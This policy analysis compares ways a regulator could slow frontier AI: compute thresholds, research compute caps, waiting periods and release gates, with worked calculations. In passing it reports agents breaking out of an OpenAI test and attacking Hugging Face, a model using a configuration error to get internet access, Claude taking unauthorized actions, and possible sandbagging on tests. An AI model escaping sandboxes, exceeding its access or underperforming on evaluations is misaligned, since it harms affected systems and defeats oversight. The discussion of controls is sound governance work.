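# Which AI activities a regulator could slow when risk rises: training, agent access to networks, and release before testing

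## What a regulator could slow, and how to compare the options

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the work takes very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. A government that wants the frontier to advance more slowly can limit the computing power that goes into new models, forbid companies to use their newest models to build the next ones, restrict what those models can reach on a network, or delay release until someone independent has tested them. People tend to call all of these measures "slowing AI", which hides how different their effects are. For example, a rule about release would not stop thieves from using a model they had already copied from the company's servers.

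The question of what to slow mostly doesn't concern existing products. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on risks from AI, points out that if a government stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

### The life of one model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. It produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Engineers usually measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A regulator can step in before the run starts, because the company first has to gather the chips and there are few places to get them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies this dependence on one narrow supply chain as a source of significant leverage. The harm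 that can already occur during pretraining is theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model as trained so far, and no later rule about the company's conduct can get it back.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, software scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model according to the scores. Many of these tasks call for tools. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions on computers with little human direction. Agents can act beyond their task during training or in the testing that follows, before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 95 percent of the roughly 1,200 agents that broke out of an OpenAI test in July 2026 ran on an internal research model. At this stage, a regulator could restrict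 the agent's access to networks and to other machines.

Next comes internal deployment, when the company uses the model itself, before public release or without one. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, write that companies appear to use their best models this way for weeks to months before the public gets them. One obvious use for a strong new model is research on its successor. Recursive self-improvement refers to AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn; in its full form, no human takes part. The harm at this stage is that each model speeds up the arrival of the next, leaving less time to check each one. Fist and Khan add that if progress accelerates, the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has could become very wide, and the company would hold that power alone. A regulator could impose a waiting period, a fixed time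 after training during which the company may not use the new model to improve future models, or a research compute cap, a limit on the computing power a company may spend on making models more capable.

Release gives customers access to a model. Running the finished model to answer their requests or do their work is called inference, as opposed to training. Some customers will misuse the model to break into networks or, in the worst case, to engineer a virus. Others will give agents production access, meaning permission to change live systems that users or operations depend on, so an agent that exceeds its task can do damage in a hospital or a bank. A regulator can slow release with a release gate, a rule that a model may not be released until specified tests are finished and judged.

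A company can often use the same chips for capabilities research, safeguards or serving customers, which is why many proposals concern how it divides them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example disclosure in which a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. The rest goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. A research compute cap would apply to the 64 percent used for capabilities research.

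Risks accumulate from training to release. A model can be stolen at any point after it is trained, and an agent that could misbehave in testing could also misbehave after release. Restricting training could therefore address all of these risks in principle, but the regulator would have to act before anyone knows what the model can do. If the regulator waits for a test result, the model already exists, and hackers could steal it or it could try to escape. According to 80,000 Hours, this is why some experts think checkpoints tied to dangerous capabilities come too late. Early restrictions can also lose force as developers learn to train more capable models within the same limits. 80,000 Hours compares this to rationing a car's fuel while engineers build a more efficient engine, which lets the car go faster on the same tank.

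### Why the question became practical in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that current models have changed this, so extra time would now be worth having. Events also strengthened the case for slowing down. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI then paused some of its training, and Anthropic later put off a pretraining run. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures at one early count and more than 1,300 later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked Washington to back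 international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The open letter is a request for tools, not a call to change speed now, as the commentator Zvi rightly insists in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter also explains why governments need to be involved: each company, and each country, is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If one company stops for a month, its competitors gain about a month. If those competitors have automated their research by then, they could gain several months, 80,000 Hours argues. OpenAI's reply to the letter, quoted in CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, put the need "at some point in the future".

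### Pause, pacing, release gate

A pause temporarily stops the improvement of frontier models. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, gives a simple rule for one in its set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to spend 100 percent of their computing power on inference for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The group still expects some progress, because people would keep finding ways to make inference more efficient, and companies might generate training data in advance and store it until the pause ends.

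Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. Dean W. Ball, a signatory quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. They expect automated research to multiply the current rate, so progress could be slower than it would otherwise become and still be faster than it is now. A regulator who takes "pacing" to mean slower than today and a company that takes it to mean slower than the expected rate could both support it while disagreeing about how fast progress should be.

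A release gate holds a model back for longer testing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says this "isn't pacing", because capabilities keep growing inside the company. That seems correct, though people use the term loosely. Amodei, for example, describes pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models while outside evaluators confirm it, which is at least partly a release gate.

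Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in operation, and he sorts the candidates by what the rule acts on:

- Input limits put fewer resources, chiefly computing power, into AI development. A research compute cap is one.
- Safety gates set standards that a company must clear before it develops further. (A release gate is narrower, since a company that fails it can carry on developing.)
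- Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time.

He would combine all of them, in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety legislation, because someone could want strict rules for agents but no limit on the speed of progress, or oppose most safety rules and still want progress slow enough for defenders to keep up.

Other writers use these labels differently. 80,000 Hours uses "speed limit" to mean a slowly rising ceiling on training compute, which Leicht would count as an input limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), "speed limits" are waiting periods meant to guard against full recursive self-improvement. Leicht's usage has the advantage of distinguishing what a rule counts, such as chips, from what it is supposed to control.

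To pass a gate, a company would typically present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it can use a given model in a given way without unacceptable harm. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access to the company's staff, systems and records, could check whether the argument matches what the company does. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

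### Seven criteria

Any of these restrictions needs a threshold (the measured level at which it begins to apply) and a trigger (the event or finding that makes the regulator apply or tighten it). The options differ on seven points.

1. Which harms the restriction reaches. Speed is only a stand-in for danger. The AI Futures Project gives the case of a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself: slowing down probably helps, but what one really wants is to take that model out of service.
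2. Whether anyone can measure the regulated quantity. Auditors can count chips and hours. Capability is harder, because a company might train its model to do badly on the tests, and an estimate of risk is largely a matter of judgement.
3. How much delay it buys, and when. Larsen and Dean estimate, roughly, that a 15 percent research compute cap from January 2027 would put off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. The figure depends on their assumptions about how AI will speed up research, which nobody can yet check. Timing matters too. The AI Futures Project thinks a constant cap buys most of its time while models are still fairly weak, when a month is worth less to safety researchers than a month with stronger models to study and use. (If companies are bad at preventing theft, the group concedes, the early months may be worth more.)
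4. How fast it takes effect. The same group believes that the US government could impose a crude slowdown now, with little setup. A limit on assessed risk would first need competent assessors.
5. How easily companies evade it. Under a rule reserving chips for customers, a company could have an outside "customer" generate training data and send it back.
6. What it costs. Companies lose revenue and perhaps their lead, and the public waits longer for medicines and whatever else better models would have brought. Giving a government discretion is also a cost. A uniform compute limit is hard to turn against one disfavoured company; a subjective risk rating is much easier.
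7. Whether it can be undone. Lifting a rule does not restore the world as it was. Leicht's objection to a pause is that development might resume later from a worse position, and stored data could make the restart abrupt.

### A simple case: the 90-day hold

Suppose a law forbids any company to release a frontier model until 90 days after its training ends, and attaches no tests.

The rule addresses only misuse by customers. During the 90 days, thieves can still take the weights, agents can still exceed their tasks on the company's own network, and the model can still work on its successor. Even against misuse, the value of the delay depends on how people use the time. The delay is useful if the company gives software firms early access to the model so they can find and repair their own security flaws. If the company tells nobody, customers get the same model three months later and are no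 better prepared for it.

Only one of the two dates needed to measure the 90 days is public. The post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* favours calendar-based rules because everyone can see when a frontier model comes out, even if its technical details are secret. But the date training finished is in the company's records. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's postponed pretraining run, whose original start date nobody outside the company ever saw.

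The rule would delay each model's release by 90 days, but a company that would have released a model every four months would still release one every four months. Progress on the company's most capable internal models wouldn't slow, except to the extent that lost sales left less money for research. The rule would at least take effect immediately for every unreleased model.

A company could cheat by declaring training finished early and continuing to adjust the model during the hold, or by releasing a new model as a minor update to an old one. The law would have to define "training ends" and "new model", and neither has an obvious definition when companies revise their models continually. The cost to a company is moderate, because it would lose up to three months of sales of its newest model but could keep selling older ones. Foreign rivals would gain less than one might expect, because some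 of them learn from American releases. ChinaTalk argues that if learning from these releases gives Chinese developers about six months of progress, a six-month hold would deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from and leave the relative balance roughly unchanged.

Undoing the rule is simple, since the government can repeal it and companies can release whatever they have held back. The public might then get several months of progress in one week. Extending the hold to internal deployment would change the first and third answers, because the company could no longer use the model to speed up work on its successor during those 90 days. It would also make the rule far harder to check, because an inspector would have to monitor the company's own servers instead of relying mostly on a calendar and product announcements.

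## Stopping or capping large training runs

A limit on training takes effect earlier than a hold on release, but the regulator has to set it before anyone knows what the new model will be able to do.

### From notice to a general halt

The mildest measure is a notice requirement, under which a company tells the government before it starts a training run above a certain size and then proceeds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold that any government put into force, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. Giving notice requires some paperwork but doesn't delay the run, and it tells officials which companies are planning which runs, information they would need to apply stricter limits. A useful notice would include the planned size of the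 run, where the chips are, and how the company intends to protect the weights.

Under a permission rule, the company can't start until an official agrees. Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model. He also wants the government to be able to block internal training that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary or secretive decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports this power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. The delay lasts as long as the review, plus the time the company needs to fix any problems the reviewers find. Since the new model doesn't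 exist yet, reviewers would have to rely on evidence about the previous model, the company's security, and its training plan.

A ceiling forbids any training run above a fixed size, regardless of the company's evidence that it is safe. Officials don't have to judge each run, but they do have to set the limit at the right level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose limits on the scale of training as part of an agreement led by the United States and China. They would also restrict dangerous AI research.

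A general halt would stop all frontier training. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, has the United States and China pause frontier development for a couple of years. Lifland wants research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious, and to resume as slowly as the race allows if China refuses. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Even a halt needs a threshold below which small runs stay legal, or it would also ban a university student from training a toy model.

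### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of a training run's size is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. The six comes from the work that each parameter does for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for those the formula takes only the active ones.)

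Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. A company that crosses either threshold takes on duties such as reporting, but it may continue training.

The same run would pass the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through. A duty to notify that began only at that point would come too late to give notice before the run, so the duty has to depend on the planned total rather than the running total.

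An inspector can also check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 20,000 of them run at 40 percent of that speed, they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in about 52 days. A company that reported half as much training from the same chips over the same period would need to explain the difference.

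*The Role of Compute Thresholds* emphasises that compute is useful to regulators because a company can estimate it before training, an outsider can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold leaves small companies and academics alone. It also reports that there is no agreed standard for what to include. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and later adjustments. The EU's AI Act counts cumulatively, adding the compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of data). Two regulators could therefore set the same compute threshold and still cover different models.

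### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

Suppose a regulator caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after two years a company could build a model with the same dangerous capability using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninth of what the cap allows.

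*The Role of Compute Thresholds* uses a slightly slower estimate, in which better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. More recent estimates are faster than either. The faster rates in this table illustrate how much the answer depends on the rate.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years for what once took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
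|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling by the same factor every year. Each reduction would extend the ceiling to smaller companies, and eventually to research groups that have never been near the frontier, so the policy would lose the advantage of leaving them alone. If gains were tenfold a year, a ceiling that officials review every two years would be a hundred times too high by each review.

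A fixed ceiling still delays progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. If efficiency also tripled each year, the combined gain was equivalent to almost four doublings of effective compute a year. Freezing the size of runs would leave only the efficiency gains, about 1.6 doublings. By this rough calculation, a ceiling cuts the pace of pretraining progress by more than half once companies reach it. If efficiency gains are nearer tenfold a year, the cut is about 40 percent.

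### Would a cap slow the research as well?

That calculation assumes efficiency gains continue at the same rate under a ceiling. They might not, because researchers find them through experiments, which also need chips.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, tried to measure how much compute the experiments need. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they build on. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. Then he worked out how many of the 36 would have been possible under caps of various sizes.

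About half of the 36 methods could still have been developed under even a very tight cap, whether it limited total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or limited hardware to eight H100s. Nine had needed a negligible number of operations. Several of those nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so the researchers could show that the results were just as good without training a whole model, though they did need enough chips to try the method at scale.

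Barnett's limits are much stricter than a ceiling on single runs. He would cap the total operations a researcher or company uses in a given period, for example at 10^21 FLOP a month. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on each run would hardly affect research like the experiments behind the Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. Those experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 2.5 million times less than the ceiling.

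The study probably understates how much compute it takes to develop innovations, because published papers leave out failed experiments and the first paper on an idea often doesn't show that it works in a large model. A company under a ceiling might have many promising methods but no legal way to test them at the scale it cares about. But researchers who were short of compute would use it more carefully, and Barnett expects that they would also look for innovations that need less compute to develop. He gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations is not the same as half of the progress. He also leaves out reinforcement learning and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pattern could differ.

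Still, corrections of this kind would have to be very large to rescue a ceiling on single runs as a way to slow research.

Caps may bite harder later. The operations that go into a typical innovation have been growing about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap at that level might slow research, but it would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025. He concludes that compute caps need other measures alongside them, such as legal limits on the research itself, which is presumably why his MIRI colleagues want both. (A research compute cap is a separate measure from a ceiling on each run.)

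### Capability from outside the big run

Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10 percent to about 25 percent that year. Gains like this came largely without bigger training runs. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, according to OpenAI's own data, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. With pretraining capped at GPT-4's level, OpenAI would still have made most of its progress in those years. A cap would matter more now, because pretraining has been improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

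A regulator can include reinforcement learning in the total, but the simple formula must also count the operations the model uses to produce its attempts. Producing them takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes about six. If the 400-billion-parameter model produced and learned from 10 trillion tokens, that would add 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a count of pretraining alone would miss almost half of the total.

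Heavy inference is harder to include in a cap on training runs. A company can get better answers from a finished model, without any more training, by letting it reason longer or running many copies on one problem. Any single request uses far less compute than training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that the total across all requests to a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A ceiling on training therefore doesn't limit what a company with plenty of chips can do with a model trained just under that ceiling.

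Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Distillation explains only part of that difference, because Chinese developers also copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy or imitate the same training tasks. The EU's method would count the operations used to generate the teacher's answers, but those are few compared with the operations used to train the teacher. A ceiling on training runs is therefore weakest against followers, who can reach a dangerous capability with a run that looks ordinary.

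Companies could also split a run. Under a 10^26 FLOP ceiling, a company might train to 9 × 10^25, save the weights, declare the model finished and start a "new" run from the same weights. Four such runs would add up to 3.6 × 10^26. A regulator could prevent this by counting all the compute used to produce the starting weights toward the new model's total, including any that another company used. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would instead have treated a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. That works for deciding who has to report, but under a ceiling it would encourage companies to split runs if each new model's count started again from zero.

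### Compute or capability?

A regulator can't test a model's capabilities before deciding whether to permit the training run that produces it, so it may have to regulate compute even though compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, relied on tests of the Astra model to conclude that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

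Compute also does not predict specific abilities well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and that the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. According to the article, however, all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, and a regulator would be surprised either way.

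In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki suggests common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen (lower is better). Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

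Efficiency gains don't erode a limit on perplexity the way they erode a limit on FLOP, because perplexity falls whether a company uses more chips or better methods. It also falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, so engineers can forecast it before a run and stop the run if it gets too low. But perplexity doesn't capture reasoning or most of what reinforcement learning adds, as Pachocki acknowledges. It is also difficult to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character would remove that distortion, though the companies would still need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

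Compute seems clearly the best of these measures for deciding who has to give notice, since a company knows it in advance and an inspector can check it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likewise recommends compute as a filter for closer scrutiny, with a way to update the threshold. But compute is a poor basis for refusing permission, and a regulator could instead use the capabilities of the company's previous model. Once a model crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the company would need approval for its next large run, including any large reinforcement learning run on the same weights. This rule would miss a newcomer whose first large model was dangerous, so the compute filter would still have to apply to everyone.

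### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026, and both left much of their research running. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs continued so that staff could test the new safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

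OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference being monitored. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. A ceiling on pretraining would not have affected the runs OpenAI stopped, because all the ones it described were reinforcement learning.

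Despite the safeguards, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic had also paused some training by the start of September. It moved pretraining researchers to security and safeguards, and each reassigned team could return only after meeting set security criteria, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. In November it announced a longer delay, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, so that it could improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. The Straits Times' *Anthropic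 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January isn't good enough. As of early December the run had not begun.

Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

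Amodei means six weeks of a lead over competitors, while Lifland is referring to the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so the January run can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. Amodei accepts that this recovers some of the lost time, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

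A rough calculation supports him on that narrower point. If efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research reduces the compute needed for a given result by about 12 percent. A 100-day run would then finish 12 days sooner, which would cut the 42-day delay to 30 days. Cutting it to two or three days requires assuming that dangerous capabilities depend much less on when this one model starts pretraining than on research that never stopped, including work on existing models. That assumption is plausible, given how much progress has come from reinforcement learning, but nobody can test it yet.

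If a government imposed the same six weeks on every company, no company would lose ground to a domestic rival, and the drawback Amodei describes would mostly disappear. Lifland's estimate would stay small as long as the research continued. The better argument for such a delay is the safety and security work a company can do during it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to this work, then more than 100 others, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. If any of that prevents the theft of the next model's weights, the delay will have been worth far more than three days.

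## Slowing the use of AI to build better AI

Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research when it postponed its pretraining run, and AI models now do much of the work in such research. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

A total ban on using AI in AI research would also forbid mundane uses. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematics their chips perform and to write code for filtering data. A cap on research compute or a waiting period could slow recursive self-improvement without forbidding these uses.

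### Dividing up a company's chips

The AI Futures Project published a design for a research compute cap in August 2026. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to run models for outside customers, and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave about 5 percent for making models more capable, which would have to cover training, experiments and any AI models the company runs as researchers.

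A company running 500,000 chips nonstop for a 30-day month would use 360 million chip-hours. At least 252 million would go to customers and at least 90 million to published safety research, leaving up to 18 million for capability work, the equivalent of 25,000 chips running full time.

Because the rule fixes shares, weak customer demand would also reduce the research allowance. If customers wanted only 210 million chip-hours, and idle chips didn't count towards the total, the company could run 300 million chip-hours in total and use 15 million of them for capability work. It would therefore have a strong reason to cut its prices to raise demand. This is one of the better features of the design for the public, because more people could use existing models.

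If the regulator raised the customers' share to 100 percent, it would impose the pause described earlier. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can run a rule that lets some training resume. It thinks officials could skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing this research outweigh the drawbacks, so they want the government to prepare now and restrict the research only if it becomes necessary.

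### How long a 90 percent cut lasts

Assume that a company spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research before the cap and 5 percent afterwards. Its research compute falls to a tenth of what it was. But companies keep buying chips. If the company's total grows 2.5-fold each year, its research compute after *t* years is

5 × 2.5^*t*

measured in percent of the original total. This gets back to 50 when 2.5^*t* = 10, which takes about two and a half years.

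The growth rate may be too low. Bug.hr's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian news report, says the combined capacity of all the main designers' AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though one company's stock could grow faster or slower. The 5 percent may be too low as well, because some safety research also makes models more capable. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

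| Share that advances capabilities | Time to regain old level if total grows 2.5-fold a year | If total grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 30 months | 23 months |
| 10 percent, counting help from safety research | 21 months | 16 months |

The cap still holds the company back when its research compute returns to its old level, because without the cap it would by then have had ten times as much. So in the first case, for as long as the rule lasts, the company stays two and a half years behind where it would have been.

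A regulator who finds this too weak could freeze the amount of research compute instead of the share. The cap might be 10 percent of what each company was using for research at the end of 2026, or zero. If the company above had 100 units of total compute then, the 10 percent cap would hold it at 5 units indefinitely. Under the 5 percent share, it would have 12.5 units after one year, 31 after two and 78 after three. A frozen amount has two drawbacks. If officials announce the baseline date in advance, companies will increase their research compute beforehand, so officials should choose a date that has already passed. The gap between the compute a company owns and what it may use for research also keeps growing, so progress could be very abrupt once the rule ends. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder", though it worries about this mainly under long international agreements.

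An intermediate option is a cap that rises at a rate officials can change. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues for this, or for a tax with a variable rate, because nobody can tell in advance when the critical period will come. A full pause that started too early would freeze development when safety efforts achieve little, and would stop people from learning when the critical period is.

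### How much slower would research go?

Cutting research compute by 90 percent would slow research by less than 90 percent. ChinaTalk makes the general point that each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tries to estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks an AI system can complete. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on compute and on algorithms, and researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Because compute and the time horizon have both been growing at steady rates, the model implies that if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also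 grow half as fast.

That result concerns growth rates. A one-time cut to 5 percent, after which research compute grows as fast as before, should on this reasoning cause a long delay and then a return to the old pace. Freezing research compute at a fixed amount would slow progress much more, because compute would stop growing altogether. The model assumes that AI could not keep improving AI through better software alone, without more chips, so it offers little reassurance about that possibility, which would worry a regulator most.

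Barnett projects that a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, which suggests that the cap would do little to limit small experiments. At the chip speeds used in the last section, 25,000 chips perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations a month. The company could therefore develop about 26 innovations a month if it used the chips for nothing else, and still several a month if most of its experiments failed.

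But the 25,000 chips would have competing uses. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP training run worked out earlier would occupy all of them for six weeks. Running a thousand copies of a model as researchers would also take chips away from the experiments those copies proposed. Unlike human researchers, the copies would count towards a compute cap. A cap on all research compute would therefore limit the automated workforce directly, which is probably the best argument for choosing it over a cap on the size of single runs.

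The delay from a cap also depends on how well a company chooses its experiments when it can't run many, and a company with very good AI researchers might choose them very well.

### Telling safety research from capability research

Suppose a team finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. The models would cause fewer accidents, but they would also be more useful, including as researchers. The AI Futures Project expects most research to improve both safety and capability in this way. A regulator would find it very hard to separate the two, because the company knows far more about its own work than the regulator does.

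The group proposes making the company publish any research it does with its safety allocation. A company that used the allocation for capability research would pay for all of the computing power and then have to share the results with its competitors. An inspector would mostly need to check that the company had published everything, which is much easier than judging what the research was for.

Publication could also make the safety research worse. A company might keep its newest code and algorithms out of the experiments because they would leak, and the researchers would then be studying systems unlike the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project isn't sure how to strike the balance, but it suggests building up the rule gradually:

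1. Start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, small enough that it would be tolerable if companies spent all of it on capabilities.
2. Require companies to publish all results and code, with exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal how a model is built.
3. Let researchers ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors see the full records and make sure that the company publishes any capability progress.
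4. Adjust the rules until the work produces safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent.

Another version lets companies keep the research secret. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The larger the gain, the more the regulator would adjust the minimum. Companies could still use their newest algorithms in the experiments, but auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. Companies could also give the computing power to outside safety nonprofits, which would have less reason to use it to build a better commercial model.

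Publishing capability insights removes a company's reason to cheat, but it does less to slow the industry, because other companies and foreign developers can use what one company publishes. If three companies each published a useful improvement, all three could use all three improvements. A regulator should therefore watch how fast the whole field is advancing, as well as whether any company is getting ahead.

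### Other ways round a cap

Research compute caps, like other input limits, can be gamed. Amodei concedes in his September essay that they may be "gameable", as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes. The article adds that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes.

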